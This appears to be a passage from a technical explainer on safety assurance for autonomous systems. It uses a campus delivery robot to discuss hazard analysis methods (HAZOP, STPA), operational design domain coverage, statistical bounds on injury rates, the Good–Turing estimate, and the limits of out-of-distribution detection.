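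Engineers can also start from a hazard and work back to the attributes. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car. For the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, they draw a fault tree, which splits an event into causes joined by "and" or "or". The conditions at the ends of the branches become attributes. Detecting the pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, light and the angle of the sun, among other things. Braking depends on speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or covered in sand or gravel.

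They then set limits for the attributes and refine them with decision trees, which learn rules from simulated drives. An engineer should read these rules before using them, because two of the printed rules conflict. For a car at 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the conditions inside the domain and the other puts them outside.

### Searching with guidewords

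A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured group discussion that chemical engineers developed for process plants. A team takes one element of a design at a time, states how it should be, and uses a fixed list of guidewords to suggest ways it could deviate from that. For each deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, what already protects against it, and what else should be done.

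The seven basic guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Applied to the 15 attributes of the campus ODD, they give 105 questions, or a little over five hours of discussion at three minutes each. This is how the row for surface might go:

| Guideword | Deviation from "asphalt, concrete, brick" | A suggestion from the team |
|---|---|---|
| No | The paving is missing | A slab removed for repairs |
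| More | The surface is rougher | Ribbed paving that shakes the laser |
| Less | The surface has less grip | Bricks polished by decades of shoes |
| As well as | Something lies on the paving | Wet leaves |
| Part of | Only part of the path is paved | Tree roots that have broken up one side |
| Reverse | No obvious meaning | None |
| Other than | The material is different | A steel plate over a trench |

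The team now works out what wet leaves would do. A robot that brakes from speed v on a level surface with friction coefficient μ travels a further

d = v² / (2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose μ is 0.7 on dry brick and 0.1 on wet leaves. From 6 km/h, the robot stops in 0.2 m on the brick and in 1.4 m on the leaves. If it normally keeps a distance of 1 m from pedestrians, it will hit someone who stops suddenly in front of it. The conditional rule shortens the distance to about 0.6 m while it is raining, but leaves stay slippery after the rain has stopped and the robot has returned to 6 km/h.

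HAZOP makes it harder to skip a question, but the answers depend on who attends. With the guideword "as well as", for example, somebody still has to think of leaves, and a groundskeeper is more likely to do so than a software engineer.

A team that reviews attributes one by one can also easily miss combinations. On a 6% downhill slope, which the ODD allows, the stopping distance on wet leaves grows from 1.4 to about 3.5 m. The team might judge the slope acceptable on its own and never reconsider it after discussing leaves.

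### Searching through the control structure

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from how a system is controlled. It treats an accident as a failure to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as specified.

For the campus robot, the analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a pedestrian, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For example, the robot could block someone's way to safety. They then draw the control structure, in which the policy sends commands to the motors and receives sensor readings, and a remote operator can stop or restart the robot.

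Next they examine each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four cases: the controller does not give the command when it is needed, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or continues it too long. Here is the command "wait":

- Not given: the robot drives onto a road in front of a car.
- Given when it causes a hazard: the robot waits at a dropped kerb while a wheelchair user is crossing the road towards it.
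- Given too late: the robot stops with its front wheels already in the road.
- Ended too soon: the robot sets off again behind the first car, in front of the second.

The hazard at the dropped kerb shows what STPA can add. The robot is waiting for a gap in the traffic, as its designers intended, but it is blocking the dropped kerb that the wheelchair user needs to leave the road. All 15 attributes are within their limits. The weather is fine, the surface is dry brick, and the other person is a pedestrian of the kind the ODD includes.

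In the last step, the analysts look for reasons the controller would give the unsafe command. The reward in training penalized collisions, and waiting at the kerb never caused one. The simulator had no wheelchair users, and the policy's state does not include the position of dropped kerbs. Possible remedies include a waiting place further back and new training scenarios. The ODD could also split "pedestrians" into groups with different needs.

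A team could find the blocked kerb through a HAZOP, and the wet leaves through STPA when looking for reasons a stop command would have too little effect. The two methods direct attention to different things, which is a reason to use both if there is time.

### Evidence on how well the searches work

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail. Participants used the methods to find safety requirements for software. On average, those who used STPA were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA (p = 0.021) and 21% more effective than those who used fault trees (p = 0.001). STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA on average. The experiment found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or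 use.

These results support STPA, but the participants were looking for software requirements, while the campus team needs to discover what lies on a footpath. A method that is good for the first task may be less good for the second. The comparison also left out HAZOP. Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, included it in an analysis of automatic emergency braking, but evaluated the methods by their applicability, using a theory of how people come to accept technology. He also discussed combining them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls STPA "arguably more effective" than HAZOP for complex systems, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

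Even a large experiment could only rank the methods against each other. Nobody has a full list of the hazards in a real environment, so the share that all the methods missed would remain unknown.

### How many combinations there are

Once the team has a list of attributes, it can measure how much of the domain its tests have covered. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of tuples, each with one value for every attribute. To get a finite number of combinations, engineers divide each attribute's values into intervals or groups, called bins. Coverage is the share of bin combinations that occur in at least one test.

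If each of the 15 attributes has 5 bins, the number of combinations is

5¹⁵ = 30,517,578,125.

Simulating one trip for each combination would take about 353 days at a thousand trips per second, and adding a 16th attribute would increase that to almost five years.

Testers therefore often aim to cover every pair of values instead. The 15 attributes form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 105 × 25 = 2,625. Each trip covers 105 of these, one for each pair of attributes, so at least 25 trips are necessary. A few dozen well-chosen trips are enough.

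Those trips would find any failure that always happens when two particular values occur together. They could easily miss one that needs three, such as a narrow path, a steep gradient and rain. There are 56,875 such three-value combinations. A randomly chosen trip has a one in 125 chance of including a given one, so 45 random trips would include it about 30% of the time.

Even the 30.5 billion combinations leave out what the robot is doing. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that an ODD describes where a vehicle may operate, but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes and turning left across traffic, and combine them with ODD conditions to produce test scenarios, but do not claim that the list is complete. The campus robot's behaviours would include overtaking a pedestrian and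 waiting at a kerb, and doing one well on a wet day is poor evidence that the robot can do the other well.

### Coverage for a collision-avoidance system

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD of a machine-learning component with the necessary completeness. It does not specify how. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure in five steps:

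1. Group related parameters, for example the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no important difference.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, through physical laws or only statistically.
3. Exclude combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide the parameters into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more for safety.
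5. Check which of the remaining combinations the tests have visited, and turn the missing ones into new tests.

Their criterion is strict: coverage is sufficient only when it reaches 100% of the combinations left after step 3.

They demonstrate the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. It has five variables: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers use only one bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory, which leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

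Physics allows further exclusions. The other aircraft flies level in their scenarios, and their own can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. If a conflict means passing within 100 feet vertically, then with τ seconds left, only aircraft within

h(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

of each other can still come into conflict, where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. With six seconds left, that is 420 feet. The researchers also exclude aircraft that are already moving apart vertically.

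| | Combinations | Visited by the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exclusions | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the exclusions | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The data came from earlier projects and had 1.97 million rows, so even a large number of tests can leave coverage low. The percentage fell because the exclusions removed more than two thirds of the visited combinations. The useful result is the list of 74,415 combinations that still need a test.

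Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. This depends on the earlier simplifications. Representing two variables by single bins divided the number of combinations by 288, while the exclusions divided it by only about 2.5. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit with six seconds left is 740 feet instead of 420. The researchers explain how to adjust the formula for this case, but the 76,416 combinations do not include it. The previous advisory is also an input to the system, but a single test now counts for all nine of its values, even though the system might respond correctly after one advisory and wrongly after another.

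They state that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A combination counts as covered after one test, even if the system behaves incorrectly in that test. Covering the inputs evenly also does not guarantee even coverage of what the network has learned, since the network may treat two nearly identical inputs very differently.

### Deriving the domain from data

Several of the same researchers have proposed using recorded data when experts cannot write the domain in enough detail. In Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded condition xᵢ lends support to the conditions near it. The support for a new condition x is

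αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to xᵢ in units of a width that the method calculates for each recorded point. Isolated points get narrower widths. The total support combines all N points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

One recorded trip at a distance of one width gives a support of 0.61, and two such trips give 0.85. At three widths, a single trip gives only 0.01. A condition belongs to the derived domain if its support reaches a threshold. The researchers use separate recordings to set this threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes conditions of the recorded kind no more often than a chosen rate, such as 10%. If they also have examples of conditions outside the domain, they narrow the widths until the support at those examples is low enough.

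The method of Christensen and colleagues handles domains with holes. A simple alternative, the convex hull, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, so it includes any forbidden region in the middle. When Christensen and colleagues excluded a region from the domain of a vertical collision-avoidance system, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they supplied examples from the region.

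They also compared derived domains with known ones, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for a horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the test points in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

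For a safety case, wrongly excluding conditions is usually better than wrongly including them, although it makes the system less useful. The more serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the campus robot often bumps into ankles in crowds, the derived domain will still include crowds, because they appear often in the recordings.

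### Estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses how well a component performs in different parts of the ODD. It divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of values such as rain, strong wind and night. Each situation has a contract with assumptions, which are beliefs about which situation the component is in, and a guarantee, an estimated probability that the component behaves correctly there.

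The estimate comes with an explicit measure of uncertainty. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the belief b that the component behaves correctly, the uncertainty u and the expected probability E of correct behaviour are

b = r / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2), E = b + u/2.

With no data, u is 1 and E is 0.5, the starting assumption. As data accumulate, u approaches zero. If the component cannot tell for certain whether it is raining, the method divides each new observation between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities.

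The researchers tested an object detector on road images and counted how many of the people in the images it found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

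The overall figure of 0.653 does not show the poor result in fog. CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighted by how often each occurs. This figure is also 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for sparse data in some situations and doubt about how often each occurs.

Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case where performance may look adequate but needs more testing. Performance seems worse than that. Although the result rests on only 22 observations, its 95% interval stays below 0.45, well short of the 0.65 in clear daylight. The interval assumes independent observations, though, and several of the 22 people may have been in the same image.

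Dividing the ODD into situations is useful, but it requires a lot of data. The campus robot's 15 attributes, with 5 bins each, would produce 30.5 billion situations, nearly all of which would be empty and stay at 0.5. The team would have to choose a few attributes that it expects to matter, and the effects of any others would be averaged out within the remaining situations. The paper's example is people in dark clothing at night, on whom failures may cluster without changing how the situations are defined.

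### An attribute nobody listed

All of these coverage figures are relative to a list of attributes. If the campus team could run all 30.5 billion combinations in its simulator, where the paving is always clean, its coverage would be 100%. Adding a 16th attribute, leaves on the path, with five bins from "none" to "thick and wet", would reduce coverage to 20%, because all the tests were run without leaves. A second missing attribute of the same kind would reduce it to 4%. The original 100% doesn't measure how many attributes are missing or how dangerous they are.

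The data-based methods have the same limitation. If the robot's logs do not record leaves, a drive over wet leaves and a drive over clean wet brick are the same data point, and no distance calculation can separate them. Herd and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as complete as the division of the ODD behind it. ISO likewise writes that in practice an ODD "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" of the place where a vehicle operates. It therefore calls for objective boundaries and a fallback when the vehicle leaves its domain, but these would not help the campus robot on wet leaves, because wet leaves are inside its domain.

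Three measures make the gap smaller, and the first is to use wide categories. "Anything on the path other than paving" includes leaves, oil, ice and spilled gravel, even if nobody has thought of all four. But a test on gravel would count as covering the whole category while providing little information about leaves, so wide categories are more useful for prompting questions than for counting tests.

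Independent review helps because different people miss different things. A wheelchair user, for example, would probably notice the blocked kerb quickly. If two teams work separately, little overlap between their lists strongly suggests that both are incomplete. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because engineers with the same training may share the same blind spots.

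Feedback from the field has an advantage over both, because real trips vary attributes that nobody listed, while a simulator varies only what its programmers put into it. A robot that drives outdoors in November will encounter leaves whether or not they are in the ODD, but the team still has to notice them. If four of 50 trips in the same bin end in a skid and the rest end well, the trips probably differ in some way that the attributes do not capture. A coverage tool that stops counting after one visit to each bin would discard this evidence.

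Field feedback also reveals rare conditions slowly. A condition that arises on one trip in 10,000 has a 3% chance of appearing during the campus robot's 300 supervised trips, and it may go unnoticed until it causes an injury.

When any of these measures reveals a new attribute, the team's coverage falls, in the example from 100% to 20%, although the robot is no less safe than before. A manager who rewards high coverage would therefore discourage people from looking for attributes missing from the list. Skoglund and colleagues recommend recording the reason for every change to an ODD and analysing its effect on safety, which would at least let a reviewer see that coverage fell because the list improved.

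## What theory can say about conditions never seen

Unlike coverage figures, a count of injuries does not depend on a list of attributes. Real trips include unrecognized conditions in proportion to how often they occur, so statistical methods can use the record of trips to put an upper bound on the total risk, provided that future trips resemble past ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trip causes an injury with the same probability p, independently of all other trips. The probability of no injuries in n trips is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long record without injuries would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this luck has a probability of 5%:

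(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After the robot's 300 supervised trips without an accident, the bound is 1%, or 10,000 injuries per million trips. That is 2,000 times the university's limit of five. Lowering the bound to five per million would take about 600,000 trips without an injury.

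The 95% means that if the true probability were above the bound, a record this good would turn up at most one time in 20. The probability that the robot meets the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the trips.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take

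3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, and the corresponding distance is under four million miles. Both figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

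Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure silly. He asks why anyone would use only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but driving a fleet that large is hardly a test before release. At human drivers' fatality rate, those miles would also include about 96 deaths.

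### Shortening the test

ISO 21448 includes a similar calculation for automatic emergency braking, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use as their starting point. The hazard is a car that brakes for no reason. In the example, this may happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If A is the acceptable rate per mile and 1 − α the required confidence, the distance to drive without an event is

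τ = −ln(α) / A.

With α = 0.05, this gives the rule of three again. The formula assumes that events are independent, never coincide, and occur in numbers proportional, on average, to the distance driven. It also assumes that the test routes cover the relevant scenarios, known and unknown, which is the hardest assumption to check.

The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses 67%. By the formula, raising this to 99% would multiply the distance by about 4.2. Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would be correct for a starting confidence level of 63%. If the car brakes for no reason before the end of the test, it fails, and the engineers may have to modify it and start again. They are not allowed to keep driving until the results look better, because that would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass by luck.

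Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce the test driving needed. One is to count a more frequent event that precedes the harm. Suppose one in 100 dangerous skids by the campus robot injures someone. The limit of five injuries per million trips then corresponds to 500 dangerous skids per million trips, and 6,000 trips without one would be enough. This works even if nobody knows what causes the skids, so it partly covers unknown conditions. But the team must calculate separately for each kind of hazardous behaviour, because counting skids would miss, for example, a robot that blocks a wheelchair user at a kerb. The figure of one in 100 also has to hold in conditions where nobody has measured it.

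Another way is extreme value analysis. The team would record the smallest distance between the robot and a pedestrian on each trip, fit a distribution to the closest encounters, and estimate how often the distance reaches zero. In the driving studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, this needed much less driving than waiting for collisions, but the results depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness. A more basic problem for unseen conditions is that close encounters on dry brick provide little evidence of how the robot brakes on leaves.

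The engineers could instead choose difficult routes and then correct the results for that choice, a technique called importance sampling. Betschinske and colleagues found no road test that had used it to justify a shorter distance. The engineers must also know what makes a route difficult. Simulated scenarios require a description of each scenario and a model that behaves like the real world.

None of the ten ways is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none can replace road testing. They admit that their ratings are subjective, but their conclusion seems right for unknown conditions in particular. Most of the savings come from adding knowledge about how harm arises, and this knowledge is least reliable in conditions nobody has studied.

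### Using prior evidence cautiously

A team knows more about its robot than how many trips the robot has made. For example, it may have verified an emergency stop or run thousands of simulations. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution for the injury rate before the trips are taken into account. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the trip record to give an updated distribution, the posterior.

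When the record contains no injuries, the bound depends heavily on the choice of prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the same bound of 3/n as before. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also regard as uninformative, puts more weight near zero and gives about 1.9/n. The campus team could reduce the trips it needs from 600,000 to about 384,000 by switching to Jeffreys' prior, without any new evidence about the robot.

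Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids choosing one prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a confidence θ that the injury rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, together with a lowest physically plausible rate. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. CBI finds the one that, after the trips, gives the least confidence that the rate is below the required limit p.

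After n trips without an injury, the worst case is easy to describe. It places the whole probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above the limit p, where an unsafe robot is most likely to go unnoticed. The confidence that the rate is within the limit is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose that the campus team aims for one injury per million trips, while the university's limit is still five. The formula gives these requirements:

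| Confidence before the trips that the robot meets the goal | Injury-free trips needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 736,000 |
| 80% | 390,000 |
| 90% | 187,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the team is already 95% confident of meeting a stricter target, so it needs no evidence from the trips. Jones quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, saying that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it. The table shows this dependence, but someone still has to justify the starting confidence of 80% or 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest historical evidence, such as how many similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. For a learned controller in a new environment, there may be few similar systems to draw on.

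A single injury can greatly reduce the worst-case confidence. Suppose the team starts with 80% confidence and sees one injury in 390,000 trips, or about 2.6 per million, which is below the limit. If the assessor still makes the seemingly cautious assumption that a good robot would just meet the goal, the confidence is 79%. The worst case is lower because good robots might be much better than the goal, which would make an injury strong evidence that this robot is not one of them. If the lowest plausible rate is one injury per 100 million trips, the worst-case confidence is only about 5%. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that naive attempts to be conservative can lead to overconfidence.

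Missing details in the record can have the same effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. A coarser log would show four errors without their types, so an assessor could not tell how many were missed interventions. They find that even a conservative use of such data may lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

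### The chance of meeting something new

The methods so far bound the rate of injuries. A team may also want to know how likely the next drive is to include a kind of condition not seen on any earlier drive. The team can estimate this probability without knowing how many kinds exist by using the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a drive shows kind i, and suppose for simplicity that each drive shows one kind. The probability that kind i stays absent for n drives and appears on the next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the probability of something new:

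P(new) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Now consider the kinds that appear exactly once in n + 1 drives. Their expected number is

Σ (n + 1) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

which is n + 1 times P(new). The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of drives, therefore estimates the probability of something new. If the campus team has logged 10,000 drives and 40 kinds of condition appear in the log exactly once, the estimate is

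40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

About one drive in 250 would show something new. (If a drive can show several kinds at once, the same fraction estimates the expected number of new kinds per drive.)

The estimate does not measure severity. If new conditions cause an injury on one in 2,000 of the trips where they occur, as in the earlier invented example, a share of 0.4% means two injuries per million trips. At one in 100, they would cause 40 per million, eight times the limit. The log would look the same in both cases until the injuries began, because the 40 kinds seen once could be dangerous surfaces or something harmless, such as unfamiliar hats.

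The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind. If the team records the exact position of every leaf, every drive is unique and the estimate is 100%. With broader kinds, such as "an object on the path", 30 of the 40 rare entries might join kinds the robot has encountered many times, and the estimate would fall to 0.1%, even with the same robot and campus. A sensible definition groups conditions that affect the robot in the same way, but the team may not know which those are until the robot fails in one of them.

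The calculation also requires the drives to be a fair sample of future ones. Ten thousand drives between April and September could give a very low estimate and still leave the team unprepared for conditions in November.

### Many rare hazards

Suppose that a car faces 1,000 different hazards and meets each of them once in ten million miles on average. It meets some hazard every 10,000 miles. If the engineers find and fix 100 of them, 900 remain, and the car still meets one every

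10,000,000 / 900 ≈ 11,100 miles.

Fixing the first 100 hazards increases the distance between encounters with unfixed hazards by 11%. Finding those 100 takes only about a million miles of driving, but the rest are harder to find because more and more encounters are with hazards the engineers have already fixed. To reach a million miles between unfixed hazards, the engineers would have to fix 990, which takes about 46 million miles of driving.

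Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has used this kind of argument since 2018. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never achieve acceptable safety if the world contains too many rare surprises. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles and then drive a billion miles. The last two rows of the table add what the engineers would find in their log.

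| | Few hazards | Many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with each | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Distance between surprises after fixing all those found | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Hazards found | All 100 | About 1,000 |
| Hazards seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |

The number of hazards seen only once distinguishes the two cars, though the early failure rate would not. By the Good–Turing estimate, the second car should encounter a new hazard about every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. Engineers can therefore check their own records for a heavy tail. If nearly every failure is of a new kind, repairs are unlikely to help much.

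Whether real roads have such a tail is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide on it has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument also assumes that each repair removes only one hazard, but one repair may remove several. For example, a robot that measures grip and slows down on slippery surfaces is safer on leaves, oil and ice. If each of the 100 repairs in the first example removed five hazards, the rate would fall by half instead of a tenth.

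Repairs may also achieve less than the example assumes. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that additional training sometimes fails to correct a behaviour. He also argues that new combinations of familiar things can be as difficult as new things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a movable one look similar but require different responses from a car. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited, and he expects some risk from them to remain. If so, a vehicle needs to recognize a surprise and respond safely without a specific repair for it.

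### What a detector can learn from familiar data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to recognize unfamiliar conditions. Developers usually train it only on familiar data, since nobody can supply examples of every surprise. This limits what the detector can achieve, whatever algorithm they use.

Some new conditions produce almost the same readings as familiar ones. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any set of readings. Every detector that sees only these readings satisfies

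alarm rate in the new condition ≤ false alarm rate + d.

The campus robot's unusually heavy parcel might have a d of 0.02 for a detector that looks at single states. If the detector raises false alarms on 1% of familiar readings, it can raise alarms on at most 3% of readings with the heavy parcel. More training data would not raise this limit, because the limit depends only on what the detector reads.

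Other new conditions produce clearly different readings, but the detector still has to classify each difference as novel or not. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry and wet roads that comes to a damp one after the rain has stopped. Similarly, two campuses could have identical training data that contain dry and wet paths but no damp ones. On the first campus, damp paths are part of the training conditions, but the sample missed them by chance. On the second, the simulator cannot produce them. Because the data are identical, any given training method yields the same detector for both campuses. That detector either accepts damp paths and misses a novel condition on the second campus, or rejects them and raises false alarms on the first.

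More data would solve this case, because damp paths would eventually appear in training on the first campus. But readings from real sensors contain thousands of numbers, and any finite sample misses most combinations of them. The detector has to rely on an assumption to classify the missing combinations, for example that conditions close to familiar ones are familiar too. Any such assumption is wrong for some possible novel condition, so no detector trained only on familiar data can detect every novel condition.

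Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the problem in a formal theory that Fang and other colleagues first presented in 2022. The theory uses a standard notion of learning called "probably approximately correct", in which an algorithm learns a task if, given enough examples, it comes as close as required to the lowest achievable error, with a probability as high as required, in every environment of a stated class. Fang and colleagues derive a condition that any class must satisfy for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable, and prove for several settings that no algorithm can succeed. They also find that some assumptions of these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, so useful detectors can exist in more restricted settings.

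In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learning, where one number of examples is enough for all cases in the class, from non-uniform learning, where the number needed may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. This is encouraging for research but less useful for a safety case, because a team that does not know which case in the class it faces cannot tell from such a result whether its 50,000 simulated trips are enough.

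Fang and colleagues mainly consider classifiers that meet unknown classes, but the examples of the heavy parcel and the damp path apply to policies too. These examples show that no detector can catch "unknown conditions" in general, so a safety case should state which kinds of novelty its detector is supposed to catch and why those kinds are the likely ones.

### When the system or its surroundings change

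All the statistical bounds assume that the same system keeps meeting the same mixture of conditions. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment may invalidate the evidence from earlier mileage. Strigini agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that would fail even if nothing changed is certainly too optimistic.

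Software updates are the most obvious problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If the campus robots make 1,000 trips a week and receive an update every Monday, no version makes more than 1,000 trips, and the bound for each version stays at 3,000 injuries per million trips. Even Jones's 100,000 cars, covering about 12 million miles a week, would need 23 weeks without an update to reach 275 million miles. Fixing a hazard also requires an update, so each fix restarts the test record.

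Discarding the whole record after each small change is probably too strict. Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to two failure rates, one before the change and one after, and let the assessor state what is known about how they are related. Suppose, for example, the team is 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that an update has not increased the risk. It can then be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the limit. This minimum falls to 75% after a second such update and to 5% after nine, unless new trips or other evidence raise it.

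Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation when a simple safety subsystem without machine learning prevents most accidents, because the overall rate may then stay roughly stable while the learned part changes. On the campus robot, this subsystem could be a bumper switch that cuts the motors. But a retrained policy may fail in different ways, including some that the switch does not prevent, such as stopping in the middle of a road.

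Expanding the domain creates a gap in the record even if the software stays the same. Suppose that the robot's record supports a rate of two injuries per million trips in daylight, and the university now wants 10% of trips to take place at dusk. To keep the average at five, the rate at dusk must not exceed

(5 − 0.9 × 2) / 0.1 = 32 injuries per million trips.

By the rule of three, the team needs about 94,000 injury-free trips at dusk, however many it has made in daylight. Collecting them in normal service would take about 940,000 trips in total. The mix of conditions can also change without anyone deciding to expand the domain, for example when a new lecture hall sends more people down a narrow path.

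Independence also fails in more ordinary ways. A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 6,000 on a ten-minute trip, but these are not 6,000 independent tests, because each situation develops from the one before. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad describe independence as at best approximate. Whole trips also resemble each other. If the 300 supervised trips took place on 30 days, and the weather and surfaces hardly varied within a day, the record may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trips. With 30 trips, the bound would be 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by allowing the probability of a failure to differ after an earlier failure.

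A policy also affects which conditions it meets. Its expected risk is

Σ d_π(s) · h(s, π(s)),

where d_π(s) is the share of time that the robot spends in state s when it follows policy π, and h(s, π(s)) is the probability that its action there leads to harm. Retraining changes the actions, and through them it also changes d_π. A new policy that keeps further from pedestrians may drive closer to the buildings and meet opening doors, which hardly appear in the old log. Replaying the log would not reveal the problem, because once the new policy steers differently, the recorded sensor readings no longer match the robot's position.

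People also respond to the policy. If students learn that the robot always stops, more of them may step out in front of it, which changes the operating conditions even though the software and the written domain stay the same. Putze and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues review, similarly say that continuously operating automation can significantly influence the situations it operates in.

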